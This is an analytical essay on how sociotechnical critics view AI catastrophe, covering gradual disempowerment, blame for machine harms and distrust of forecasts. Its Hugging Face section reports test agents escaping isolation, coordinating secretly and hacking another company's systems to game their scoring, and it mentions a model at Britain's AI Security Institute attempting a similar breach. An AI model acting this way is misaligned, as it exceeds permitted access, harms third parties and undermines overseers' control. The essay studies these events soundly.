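*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) condenses gradual loss of control into three steps: AI systems acquire general capabilities, they displace human labour, and humans lose their autonomy. People appear in this summary only as victims. Jedlička (2026) makes a similar complaint in *Why do we need social singularity?* about the longer accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues. He finds them largely technologically deterministic and objects that they include only feedback that makes the danger worse. He thinks a realistic account would also include people's efforts to stop it.

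Jedlička points out that people act on their interpretation of events, and that this can change the events themselves. If enough customers believe that a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. The spread of AI will likewise depend on what people believe about it, and many may come to see it as a threat well before it has done most of the harm in these scenarios.

They may then organise, as workers have before. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on AI. Jedlička imagines a future conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and incomes depend on the technology, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost their work or independence to it. He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has long regulated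 markets and protected workers, China's Communist Party tightly controls its economy, and the United States has relied more on voluntary measures. He thinks a single, worldwide slide into disempowerment seems unlikely.

He adds that fear of powerful AI could change society before such AI exists. He calls this a "social singularity", by analogy with the technological singularity, the supposed point at which AI development accelerates beyond human control. If the fear led governments to halt development, the prediction would have helped to make itself false. Bernie Sanders's call for a ban on superintelligence after Coxon's resignation was a small step in this direction, though such a call is still far from legislation.

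Jedlička exaggerates when he writes that the feedback in these accounts is "exclusively" positive, meaning that it reinforces the danger. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulating risk zigzags to allow for local recoveries, and she mentions a threshold beyond which stabilising feedback "can no longer contain an escalating process". Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, boycotts, regulation, protest and revolution. Jedlička is partly right, though, because resistance achieves little in either account. When Kasirzadeh's citizens resist surveillance, their governments respond with more of it. Kulveit and colleagues mention protest mainly to explain why it would stop working.

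So the disagreement is mostly about whether resistance would succeed. The Luddites in Jedlička's history are good evidence that people fight back when machines threaten their living, but they are poor evidence that such resistance works. He concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and he writes that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order, delaying change for decades or fixing a society's path permanently.

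His point about differences between countries is stronger. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, humanity has been resilient because its many parts tend to fail in different ways and at different times. If Europeans kept their influence while others lost theirs, the loss would not be global, and Europe might later offer a model for recovery. Kulveit and colleagues worry that competition would remove this protection, since a country that gave up the economic and military benefits of AI would fall behind those that did not. Whether it would fall far enough behind to have to give in depends on international politics, and neither side has much evidence about that.

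### A small model of resistance

A simple model with invented numbers shows how much the outcome depends on resistance. Suppose people have lost 5 per cent of their influence over institutions, and this loss grows by a tenth each year. It reaches 5.5 per cent after one year and 100 per cent after about 31 years.

Now suppose that people resist more as they lose more. Each year, resistance lowers the growth rate by 0.25 times the current level of erosion:

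Growth rate = 10% − (0.25 × erosion)

At 20 per cent erosion, resistance cuts the growth rate from 10 per cent to 5 per cent. At 40 per cent erosion, it cuts the rate to zero and erosion stops. People have then permanently lost 40 per cent of their influence but keep the other 60 per cent.

This assumes that people who have lost 40 per cent of their influence can resist as effectively as people who have lost none. If their ability to resist instead falls in proportion to their influence, at 40 per cent erosion they have only 60 per cent of that ability left. Resistance then takes 6 points off the growth rate instead of 10, so erosion keeps growing at 4 per cent a year and never stops. If their ability to resist falls only half as fast as their influence, erosion does stop, but at a higher level.

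| Assumption about resistance | Erosion after 20 years | Final outcome |
|---|---|---|
| There is none | 34% | Reaches 100% after about 31 years |
| It keeps its full strength | 20% | Settles at 40% |
| It weakens half as fast as people lose influence | 21% | Settles at about 55% |
| It weakens as fast as people lose influence | 21% | Reaches 100% after about 54 years |

The conclusion therefore depends on whether resistance weakens as people lose leverage. This would be hard to find out in time, because after 20 years erosion is at 20 or 21 per cent either way. Someone who measured only erosion could not tell whether it would stop at 40 per cent or continue until it was complete.

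Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons why people's ability to resist would weaken. A strike has little force if AI can replace the strikers, and a government with automated police need not fear that its officers will side with the crowd. It might even detect planned protests and stop them before they began. Kulveit and colleagues also borrow a projection from economists in which wages rise at first and collapse only shortly before automation is complete. If that happened, people would have less reason to object early on, when they had more power to do so. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds that institutions which regard human judgement as an expensive bottleneck hand more decisions to AI, and that people who no longer make decisions eventually lose the skill to challenge them.

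Jedlička, however, describes mechanisms that could make resistance stronger. The workers whom AI threatens are now often highly skilled professionals, who may organise better than weavers or farm labourers could. Ideologies can spread quickly even when the grievances behind them grow slowly. Psychologists have also found that people who feel they are losing a freedom often try to win it back, which he offers as a reason to expect more resistance as AI becomes more intrusive. If resistance were twice as strong as in the formula, erosion would stop at 20 per cent.

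Other researchers have begun to model such feedback more rigorously. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), for instance, expresses mathematically the central loop that Kulveit and colleagues describe in words. Even a better formula would need evidence about how resistance changes. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how well traditional democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes, which would be more informative here than counting the jobs AI has taken. Smooth curves like these also leave out the sudden revolts that Jedlička expects, which might reverse decades of erosion in a few months, or fail and speed it up.

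### Disempowerment without extinction

Even complete erosion would be existential only if it were permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that deciding which kinds of influence matter is also a value judgement. Some people might accept 40 per cent erosion in exchange for prosperity, while others would see it as a disaster.

Disempowerment is much easier to derive from sociotechnical theory than extinction. Sociologists already study how people lose power over institutions while keeping the right to vote, but to derive extinction they would also have to show how a disaster would kill the last survivors. Kulveit and colleagues write only that disempowerment "could plausibly lead to human extinction", because people need a large share of the world's resources and might no longer be able to obtain it. They cite a bolder forecast by the researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated a 50 per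 cent chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI and go extinct as a result, through pollution, resource depletion or armed conflict. He thought this would most likely involve industries so fully automated that they could sustain an economy without people. A theory of institutions cannot establish that claim about future technology.

A sociologist can also accept that AI will become powerful and still reject permanent disempowerment on sociological grounds. Past societies have resisted, split into factions and taken different paths, and Jedlička gives reasons to think that societies would do so again. But he writes that control "could still be lost permanently", and that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before any revolt. His historical cases are also limited because, as Kulveit and colleagues emphasise, every ruler and employer so far has needed human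 beings. The Luddites' employers, for example, still needed workers after the riots. No past case shows what happens to a protest movement when the people in power need none of its members.

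## Why do the critics insist on human responsibility?

Sociotechnical critics want investigators to trace the harm a machine does back to the people and firms that built, sold or used it. Their reason is partly moral, since a machine can't pay damages or answer to a court, and partly practical, since only people can decide to build the next machine differently. This also explains some of their hostility to warnings about extinction. They fear that if the public comes to see AI as an actor with its own aims, people will stop asking what the company did.

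### "Who put the knife in the hand of the robot?"

Johnson and Verdicchio took an early version of this position in *AI Anxiety* (2017). They were responding to Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and others who had warned that AI could get out of control, and to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. They agreed that people have good reasons to be anxious about AI, but thought three mistakes had directed the anxiety at the wrong target.

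Johnson and Verdicchio used the term "sociotechnical blindness" for the mistake of looking only at AI programs and leaving out the people who create, install and maintain them. A trading program is just lines of code, and it affects prices only because there is a stock exchange, companies behind the shares, and people who want to make money. They compared Bostrom's scenario, in which AI no longer needs humanity, to a stock exchange where bots keep trading after everyone has lost interest in profit.

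Another mistake is to confuse two kinds of autonomy. People are autonomous because they can choose how to act, which is why others can expect them to obey laws. Engineers may call a machine autonomous merely because it steers itself around a room with sensors, or because its designers can't predict exactly what it will do. Johnson and Verdicchio illustrate the confusion with a scenario by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, in which a robot built to play chess kills a person who tries to unplug it. They ask, "who put the knife in the hand of the robot?" Somebody would have had to give it an arm, sensors and software that could handle a knife.

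The critics also argue that people are wrong to imagine the end of a technology's development while skipping the steps that lead there. Before anyone could build a superintelligence, people would have to make many decisions about what to fund, what to design and which tasks to hand over to machines, so the nature of computation alone does not determine the future.

These are good arguments against the view that an AI takeover is inevitable. They are weaker against the view that one is possible, because people can be responsible for every decision that leads to a machine and still be unable to control it afterwards.

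The point about autonomy also fails against some of the arguments it targets. Omohundro's robot doesn't need free will to resist being unplugged, only software that is good at finding ways to win chess games, since it can't win any while unplugged. But some writers do make the mistake that Johnson and Verdicchio describe. In their review of papers on existential risk, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) found one that defined intelligent machines as sentient and another that predicted AI would develop motives as it became aware of its own mortality.

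Johnson and Verdicchio themselves wrote that "inadequately bounded AI can go out of human control", and that switching it off will become more disruptive as people come to depend on it. But they rejected the idea that AI could get out of control without human decisions. Their advice was to "follow the humans" by asking who is investing in AI, whose interests it serves, and who decides that a system has had enough testing.

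### Blaming the nearest person

Holding humans responsible can still mean blaming the wrong person. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, examined accidents in which the blame fell on an operator who had only limited control over an automated system. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

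One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to France, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors. The autopilot could not work without them, so control passed to the pilots, and the aircraft lost the automatic protections that normally prevent a stall. In a stall, the nose is too high and the wings lose lift. A pilot has to point the nose down to recover, but one of the junior pilots pulled it up.

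The aircraft's design made his mistake harder to correct. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing, and at one point one pushed forward while the other pulled back. The nose rose so far that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped announcing a stall. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning returned. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

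French investigators named several causes, including the crew's responses, their training and the feedback they got from the aircraft. American news reports focused on the pilots. CNN mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus had known about the icing problem and begun to replace the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft. Elish adds that the two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automation, and that pilots' skills fade when they do little flying by hand. Under the certification rules, an autopilot is working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. The rules did not cover failures in the interaction between pilot and machine, so officially only the pilots could have failed.

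Similarly, after an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, the local police chief said within days that Uber "would likely not be at fault" and mentioned possible charges against the backup driver.

Elish also gives a counterexample. In the 1980s a computerised radiation machine, the Therac-25, gave massive overdoses to patients in six known accidents. The technicians' only sign that it had malfunctioned was patients' reports of pain. A New York Times headline blamed a "Computer Mistake", but that did not protect the manufacturer, which faced the lawsuits. Elish thinks the timing was part of the reason, because the accidents became public only after months of inquiries had assigned the fault.

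### Tigers, viruses and dogs

Critics who object to describing AI as an actor may be making any of three claims:

- AI has no agency.
- Saying that AI has agency excuses the people who made it.
- Regulators should therefore ignore AI's agency and look only at people.

It is easy to slide from the claim that AI models lack agency to the claim that talk of their agency may help companies avoid liability. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) deny that a model's outputs reflect any "independent intent, knowledge or agency" and warn that talk of rogue agents may help to build a company's defence. In Democracy Now!, Gebru's complaint about the marketing of superintelligence includes the related charge that companies want to avoid being held "liable through existing laws".

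A company can use a true statement as an excuse. Suppose a tiger jumps a zoo's fence and mauls a visitor, and the zoo blames the tiger. The tiger did act on its own, and saying so might distract a jury from the height of the fence, but the zoo is still responsible. In English and American law, the keeper of a dangerous wild animal is generally liable for the injuries it causes, even if the keeper took reasonable care. The law is this strict partly because tigers act without their keepers' direction. So talk of AI agency could help AI companies escape blame even if AI really had agency.

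A laboratory that carelessly releases a virus is responsible for the harm, even though the virus then multiplies, mutates and spreads without anyone's help. The people in charge of a tiger are also responsible for the harm it does, although a tiger, unlike a virus, has aims. Critics therefore don't need to settle whether AI has agency before they hold a company to account. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* suggests one legal route. Lawyers call an activity such as blasting with explosives ultrahazardous when it is so dangerous that whoever carries it out must pay for the harm, even if they weren't negligent.

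Under the old common-law rule, which many places have since made stricter, a dog's owner was liable for a bite only if they knew, or should have known, that the dog was dangerous. The owner's excuse was that they had no reason to expect the bite. Calling a machine "rogue" suggests both that it acted by itself and that nobody could have expected it to, but only the second is much of an excuse. Nguyen and colleagues come close to saying this when they accuse companies of wanting to present the problem as novel and exceptionally complex.

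Someone who writes safety rules for AI agents needs to know what the agents tend to do when nobody is directing them, whatever philosophers call those tendencies. Similarly, a zoo inspector can't say how high a tiger fence should be without considering what tigers want and how high they can jump.

### Speed bumps and photocopiers

STS scholars have particular difficulty defending the claim that machines have no agency, because one of their field's best-known traditions grants agency to nonhumans. In actor-network theory, which Bruno Latour, Michel Callon and John Law developed in the 1980s, anything that affects what happens is an actor. A speed bump makes drivers slow down, much as a police officer would, so Latour would include both in an explanation of why a street is safe. It would be odd to count a speed bump as an actor but not an AI agent that breaks into a company's computers.

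Agency in Latour's sense does not require goals, however, since even a speed bump has it. Actor-network theory therefore gives no reason to think that AI has goals, though it makes it harder to object in principle to calling AI an actor. It also makes blame harder to assign, because if an action comes from a whole network of people and things, a court may not know whom to hold responsible.

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman accepts that people and machines produce actions together, but she denies that their roles are interchangeable, since people have to make up for everything the machine can't perceive. At Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, she studied people trying to use a photocopier with a computerised help system. The machine could detect only a few of their actions, such as pressing a button, but the users took whatever it displayed as a response to what they were doing, so they often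 got stuck. Suchman also asks who decided where a machine begins and ends, because describing it as an independent agent hides the work of its designers and maintainers.

Elish takes a similar view of aviation. She describes agency as "distributed" between people and computers, but considers it reasonable to hold humans accountable, because nonhuman things can't answer to society in a way that serves justice. On this view, people and machines can share agency while responsibility remains with people. This distinction deals with most of the tension within STS, but it doesn't help predict what a machine will do.

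### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, with some of their safeguards reduced. Agents running on these models left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

In July, weeks before that statement, some critics said that the agents had done as instructed. In Stokel-Walker's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (2026), the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward said, "It was asked to do something, and it did it." In KTVU's *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*, the social scientist Hannes Cools said that the system had followed "specific instructions" and that switching off safeguards was a human decision. Both spoke soon after OpenAI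 admitted responsibility, when little detail was available.

In August, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published a fuller account of the agents' behaviour, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, was under contract to METR. They analysed more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

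A flaw in the test gave many of the agents impossible tasks. They searched for ways to get a passing score anyway, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked. To gather information for the others, some ran experiments that might have made them fail their own tasks. Greenblatt (2026), in a shorter post with the same title, added that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

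The claim that the agents followed instructions fits this evidence badly. No person appears to have told them to attack Hugging Face. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that some asked whether an action was "within scope", and that one suggested they needed permission.

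Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, makes a better version of the argument. In PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026), she said the models were pursuing an objective OpenAI had trained them to pursue. Training can reward a high score even when the model gets it in a way its instructions forbid. If that happened here, the agents broke their instructions by doing what their training had rewarded. AI safety researchers would call that misalignment, so Khlaaf and METR's investigators may disagree less about the cause than about words such as "intent".

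Khlaaf also thinks the investigators read too much into the agents' language. She said it resembled human hackers' message boards from the early 2000s, which may have been in the training data. An agent that wrote "OH MY GOD!" on finding the others need not have felt anything, but the evidence that hundreds of agents took part does not depend on what their exclamations meant. The investigation had other weaknesses, since the team spent only six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they described as often unreliable.

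### Who was to blame?

Nguyen and colleagues used OpenAI's own disclosures to reconstruct what its staff knew.

| Date in 2026 | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| 26 May | A team noticed an agent using a message board and gaining internet access that the rules did not allow, but shut nothing down |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff advised that they did not need to stop the test |
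| 5 July | Another alert revealed a serious compromise of OpenAI's own systems |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed the tests after partial fixes |
| 20 July | OpenAI confirmed that its models had attacked Hugging Face |
| 29 July | Staff found the last copy of a model still running |

Khlaaf said that OpenAI had deployed the agents without monitoring and given them an impossible task to see what would happen. The alerts show there was some monitoring, and Wijk and colleagues write that the impossible tasks were unintentional. These corrections do little to excuse OpenAI, since ignoring alerts is arguably worse than having no monitoring. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier" response.

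OpenAI deserves blame whether or not the agents followed its instructions, because it either gave them reckless instructions or let them keep running after they had disobeyed and it had received weeks of warnings. Without relying on any theory of machine agency, Public Citizen's *Congressional Open Letter* (2026) held the company responsible because it set the objectives and controlled the safeguards.

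By November, a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general were investigating the incident, despite talk of rogue agents. OpenAI did not blame only its models. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the failure was one of security as much as of alignment. This is evidence against the claim that describing AI as an agent automatically excuses its makers, although the inquiries could still end in OpenAI's favour.

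Nguyen and colleagues are more convincing about what investigators examine. METR's agreement with OpenAI covered what the agents did, but not whether the safeguards worked or how well the company had investigated itself. The public therefore has an independent account of the agents' actions but must rely largely on OpenAI to learn what its managers did. Elish's work suggests a further danger, that people will blame the employees who advised against stopping the test and no one above them.

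### Predicting the next incident

The two readings differ much more about the future. If the agents simply followed instructions, clearer instructions and ordinary security should prevent a repeat. On METR's account, we should expect agents to break rules again where doing so might raise their score, and to do more damage as they become more capable, so we would want containment that still works when an agent ignores its instructions.

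Evidence from tests by other organisations favours METR's account. Tech Policy Press reports that a model being tested at Britain's AI Security Institute tried to breach the institute's infrastructure to find answers to an impossible task. According to LawAI, METR had already found that models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tests. OpenAI's poor security can't explain behaviour in these tests. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* predicts more significant incidents as AI systems become more capable.

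None of this shows that AI agents are close to taking over the world. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last. PBS quoted her as saying that it felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover, but nobody knows how to measure that distance. The agents were trying to get a passing score, they depended on OpenAI's computers, and OpenAI eventually shut them down.

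The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists more informative questions that METR wants future investigators to ask: whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. An investigator could answer both by trying to predict the agent's behaviour while still holding the company responsible for it, since people chose the training.

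Khlaaf rejects Cotra's conclusion but accepts that AI could cause a disaster. When PBS asked her about machines escaping control, she pointed to Chernobyl, where a reactor ran out of control without being intelligent. She agreed that people could build AI with a "runaway and catastrophic effect", and said that the cause would be negligence. Her view that humans are responsible is therefore compatible with a disaster of any size.

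However, the usual ways of holding a company responsible would not work after a very large disaster. Lawsuits and fines come after the harm, and no company could pay for a disaster that costs more than it owns. After an extinction, nobody would be left to bring a lawsuit. Critics who care about responsibility therefore have their own reason to want rules that apply before the harm. Khlaaf proposes compulsory audits, as in aviation and nuclear power, by inspectors whom the company does not choose and who can see all the information they need.

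## Why do the critics distrust forecasts of powerful AI?

Rules meant to prevent a disaster depend on some idea of what the disaster would be. Even the safety audits Khlaaf proposes need such an idea, since an inspector has to know what to look for. The most detailed ideas about AI disasters come from forecasters and AI developers, and many sociotechnical critics distrust both.

Some critics doubt that anyone can forecast a technology's future well enough to plan around the forecast, while others doubt that AI will ever be capable enough to do what the forecasts describe. A person can hold either view without the other. A historian might think superintelligence quite possible and still consider every predicted arrival date a guess. A linguist who is sure that language models will never reason is making a forecast of her own, so she can't object to forecasts in general.

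### The slide from "if" to "then"

STS scholars think that funding, laws and customers' wishes help determine what engineers build, so a forecast of AI would have to predict all of those as well. Technological determinists believe instead that technology develops by its own logic. If that were true, a forecaster could extend a trend in much the same way that an astronomer predicts an eclipse, which nothing people do will change.

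*If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007) applied this objection to the ethics of nanotechnology and human enhancement. Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science, complained about charts that extend Moore's Law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip, to all technology. The doubling continued for decades, but Nordmann pointed out that the computer industry used Moore's Law as a roadmap, which helped to make it true. The doubling is therefore better evidence of what companies can do when they aim at a shared target than of a law of history.

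One of his examples concerns devices that let paralysed people spell out words on a screen by concentrating. In 2002 a patient could transmit 2 bits a minute, and four years later 40 bits, or about five letters. According to the draft minutes of a workshop, the devices might match the speed of natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate.

Two measurements don't determine a rate of progress. Suppose speech takes 6,000 bits a minute, which is 150 words of five letters at eight bits a letter. The devices would reach that speed in about 2013 if their speed multiplied by 20 every four years, but not until the 27th century if it rose by 38 bits a minute every four years.

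The workshop's guess was roughly right, although its reasoning was poor. In 2023 researchers reported implants that turned paralysed patients' attempted speech into text at more than 60 words a minute, which is slower than conversation but not drastically so. Critics who show that a forecaster's method is poor have therefore not shown that the forecast is wrong.

Nordmann mainly criticises a habit of argument he calls the "if and then". A writer begins with something that might happen, such as machines that read thoughts, and moves to a consequence that supposedly needs attention now, such as new privacy laws. By the end of the sentence, the writer treats the speculation as a fact. In Nordmann's most extreme example, someone starts by asking whether it would be murder to withhold a cure for ageing, if one existed. The question then becomes a claim that anyone who doubts the research is complicit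 in murder. He thinks this habit is harmful because "ethical concern is a scarce resource", and people who direct it at incredible futures have less left for technologies that are already changing the world.

Bareis and colleagues apply Nordmann's criticism to existential risk from AI. They write that nobody can prove or disprove such futures, only judge how plausible they are. They want researchers to focus less on the worst imaginable consequences and more on the conditions any such future would require, including the infrastructure and companies AI depends on.

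The critics are right that nobody can verify a forecast of extinction in advance, but researchers can test some of the steps that would lead to it. For example, people could only speculate in 2007 about whether an AI agent would break rules to reach a goal, but in 2026 investigators could answer that question from the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack.

Nordmann contrasts speculation of the kind made about AI with global warming, which helps explain why scholars who distrust AI forecasts accept those of climate scientists. Before governments debated what to do about warming, they were satisfied that the trend was real or at least highly plausible, and they did not have to assume any scientific breakthrough. The main questions were whether the present trend would continue and whether people could change it. Forecasts of superintelligence depend on a breakthrough, or at least on a trend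 continuing far beyond anything researchers have measured. Nordmann also accuses speculative writers of confusing what the laws of nature permit with what engineers can build.

### What people gain from forecasts

A forecast can have effects long before anyone can check it. Researchers in the sociology of expectations, a branch of STS, study how promises about a technology attract investors, recruits and political allies, who then help to build it. The name "artificial intelligence" comes from a funding application for a 1956 summer project. John McCarthy and his co-authors wanted one label for the diverse problems they hoped to study, and one that would distinguish their work from the neighbouring field of cybernetics. Bender (2026), in the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, calls the name a marketing term. According to figures Bender cites, worldwide investment in AI reached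 $252.3 billion in 2024, and AI companies received 64 per cent of the money that went to American start-ups in the first half of 2025.

The sociology of expectations only partly supports the critics' distrust. When promises bring in hundreds of billions of dollars for chips and researchers, the promised systems become more likely to exist. Moore's Law came true partly in this way. Forecasts can also prevent what they predict, as in Jedlička's scenario, where people stop AI because they fear it. A scholar who believes that forecasts shape the future therefore has a reason to take the influential ones seriously, even if the forecasters were mainly raising money.

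Critics can exaggerate a technology's power too, which the STS scholar Lee Vinsel named "criti-hype". *The Cost of Staying with the Trouble* (Nafus, 2026) defines it as criticism that gains its power by inflating what its target can do. For instance, a writer who warns that a company's software controls voters' minds is repeating what the company tells its advertisers. The charge is fair only if the claim is exaggerated, so it can't settle whether AI is dangerous. A report that AI agents broke into a company's servers isn't criti-hype if the break-in happened.

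Suchman (2023), in *The uncontroversial 'thingness' of AI*, has a related worry about the word "AI". People who argue over whether AI is biased, dangerous or overrated all assume that AI is a single thing. That assumption encourages further investment, and critics who leave it unchallenged may help sustain it. In a passage that the blogger Stephen Downes reproduces, she blames "a strategic vagueness that serves the interests of its promoters". Journalists, officials and members of the public who are unsure what the word refers to assume that somebody else knows.

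Her warning is useful for judging forecasts. "AI will surpass humans by 2030" is hard to assess because "AI" covers programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess and write text, and progress in one need not bring progress in another. A more precise forecast, such as "A language model with internet access will be able to break into a company's servers", is much easier to check, though not necessarily less alarming.

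Dawn Nafus, who until recently led a sociotechnical research lab at Intel, measured how much attention AI now takes up in science and technology studies (STS). She went through the programme of the Society for Social Studies of Science's meeting in Seattle. Of 1,389 presentations and other events, 329, or 24 per cent, were clearly about AI, including her own talk. She judged mainly by titles and left out talks on data in general, robotics and social media, so a broader definition would give a higher share.

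Nafus says many of the talks carefully avoided both criti-hype and the mistake that Suchman describes, but she worries about what STS scholars are not studying while they focus on AI. Funders reserve money for AI and universities advertise jobs for AI specialists, so researchers have to fit their other interests under that label.

They also no longer have to explain why their subject matters. Annemarie Mol couldn't assume that readers of her well-known book on atherosclerosis cared about hardened arteries, so she had to show what larger question the disease illustrated. Nafus fears that much work on AI skips this effort and ends up in a "muddled middle", where it neither influences policy nor offers new ideas.

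Nordmann made a similar complaint about wasted attention, but Nafus directs hers at the critics. Her count shows that AI occupied about a quarter of one conference. It does not show what AI displaced, because she had no earlier count to compare it with. It also does not show how many speakers discussed extinction or what they thought about it.

### Preparing without predicting

In 2008, the philosopher Rebecca Roache argued against Nordmann that if ethicists avoided speculative scenarios, science would advance without ethical guidance and some of the most important projects in ethics would have to stop. In her view, ethicists should judge a scenario by how much good people can do by thinking about it, rather than by how speculative it is. An unlikely outcome may deserve preparation if it would be bad enough. For example, a 1 per cent chance of losing eight billion lives is an expected loss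 of 80 million lives.

Nordmann could reply that somebody made up the 1 per cent, and that anyone can make up a similar figure for any disaster. This is a serious problem for Roache's approach, because a large enough imagined loss can make even a tiny invented probability look important. But people who ignore the danger also rely on a figure, one close to zero, and they need to justify it too.

Nordmann quotes Nick Bostrom's claim that any picture of the year 2050 without human-level AI "is making a big assumption that could well turn out to be false". He accuses Bostrom of moving from "we can't be sure" to "both outcomes are equally likely", and compares this to creationists who want equal treatment because biologists can't offer absolute proof. Nordmann is right that ignorance does not make the odds even, but Bostrom's claim depends only on the premise that people who plan for a future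 without such machines are making a prediction.

Critics of AI also make predictions. Nafus urges scholars and their associations to make use of "the approaching burst of the AI bubble" when they talk to policymakers. The bubble may well burst, but that is a forecast, like a predicted date for superintelligence.

Other writers have looked for rules that would make speculation respectable. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* draws on the history of environmental ethics to argue that speculation can bring out neglected values, suggest new ways to frame an issue and raise questions that nobody would otherwise ask. Armin Grunwald accepts speculation if writers state what kind of knowledge it rests on, though he would call the result exploratory philosophy, not applied ethics. His condition would meet much of Nordmann's complaint, because readers would still see the "if". It would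 also require more caution from confident writers on both sides of the AI debate.

STS scholars developed a method for acting under this kind of uncertainty, called anticipatory governance, partly in response to nanotechnology. They describe several plausible futures, rather than trying to pick the likeliest, and discuss them with members of the public as well as experts. They also work alongside researchers while designs can still change, and try to build institutions that could cope with more than one outcome. A fire brigade prepares in a similar way when it buys ladders, trains crews and inspects buildings without knowing which house will burn.

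For AI, the equivalents might include independent inspectors, mandatory incident reporting and a tested procedure for stopping a training run. These would be worth having whether the next disaster involved a biased hospital model or an agent that nobody could control. Critics could therefore prepare for a loss of control without accepting any estimate of when it might happen.

Preparing for possible futures without forecasting them has limits. Fire brigades have learned from many thousands of fires, but an existential catastrophe would leave no chance to learn from it. Somebody also has to decide which futures are plausible enough to prepare for, and that involves forecasting. A committee that leaves loss of control off its list because the idea sounds like science fiction is predicting that it won't happen.

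### Stochastic parrots and unsolved problems

The best-known expression of doubt about what AI can do is "stochastic parrots", a phrase Bender, Gebru and colleagues coined for language models in 2021. A model learns which words tend to follow which, and on this view it strings likely words together without knowing what they mean. In 2026 Bender still writes that chatbots, at a fundamental level, only manipulate linguistic form.

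She argues that readers supply the meaning, because people make sense of any text by imagining a mind behind it. People did this in 1966 with ELIZA, a simple program that turned users' statements into questions. Its inventor, Joseph Weizenbaum, was shocked when his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

Bender also objects on scientific grounds when companies claim that a model can reason because it does well on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. She argues that a good score is weak evidence without a theory of how the system produces its answers, since a model might score well by predicting likely words without reasoning.

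She calls AI a "con", as she and Alex Hanna did in their 2025 book *The AI Con*. She says part of the con is that salespeople use the chatbot's illusion of thought to make quite different products seem intelligent. She also complains that companies hide the human labour behind their machines. Workers in Mexico remotely operated supposedly self-driving cars in the United States when necessary, and workers in India handled payments for Amazon's "just walk out" shops.

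Events in 2026 have weakened part of this case. *Is This the Singularity?*, a blog post from October, describes several of them. In September OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. The company's announcement doesn't establish that the proof is correct, but mathematicians can check it without trusting the company. The model also can't simply have copied a finished solution from its training data if nobody had one. If the proof holds, it will be hard to argue that models can't do original intellectual work, whatever is going on inside them.

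The post also cites Anthropic's report that its models wrote 80 per cent of its new code in May. This is weaker evidence, because the company is measuring itself and the figure does not show how much work people did to specify, check and correct the code.

The attack on Hugging Face is harder to dismiss than a test score because the agents broke into a real company's systems, and no hidden workers were steering them. A language model produces only text, but when a developer connects it to a computer, the computer can carry out some of that text as commands. According to the post, Axios has reported that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which outside evaluators would consider their models' actions problematic.

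Bender is also only partly right that the technologies called AI are separate systems, each built for one purpose. That is true of a chess program or software for predicting protein shapes, but a single language model can translate a letter, write code and look for weaknesses in a website.

Other parts of her argument still hold. None of these events shows that a model understands what it writes or has a mind. But they suggest that whether it does matters less for safety than she implies, because a model can use a stolen password without understanding it. Her demand for severe testing before anyone uses an AI system is more urgent now, because some of the recent break-ins began during tests.

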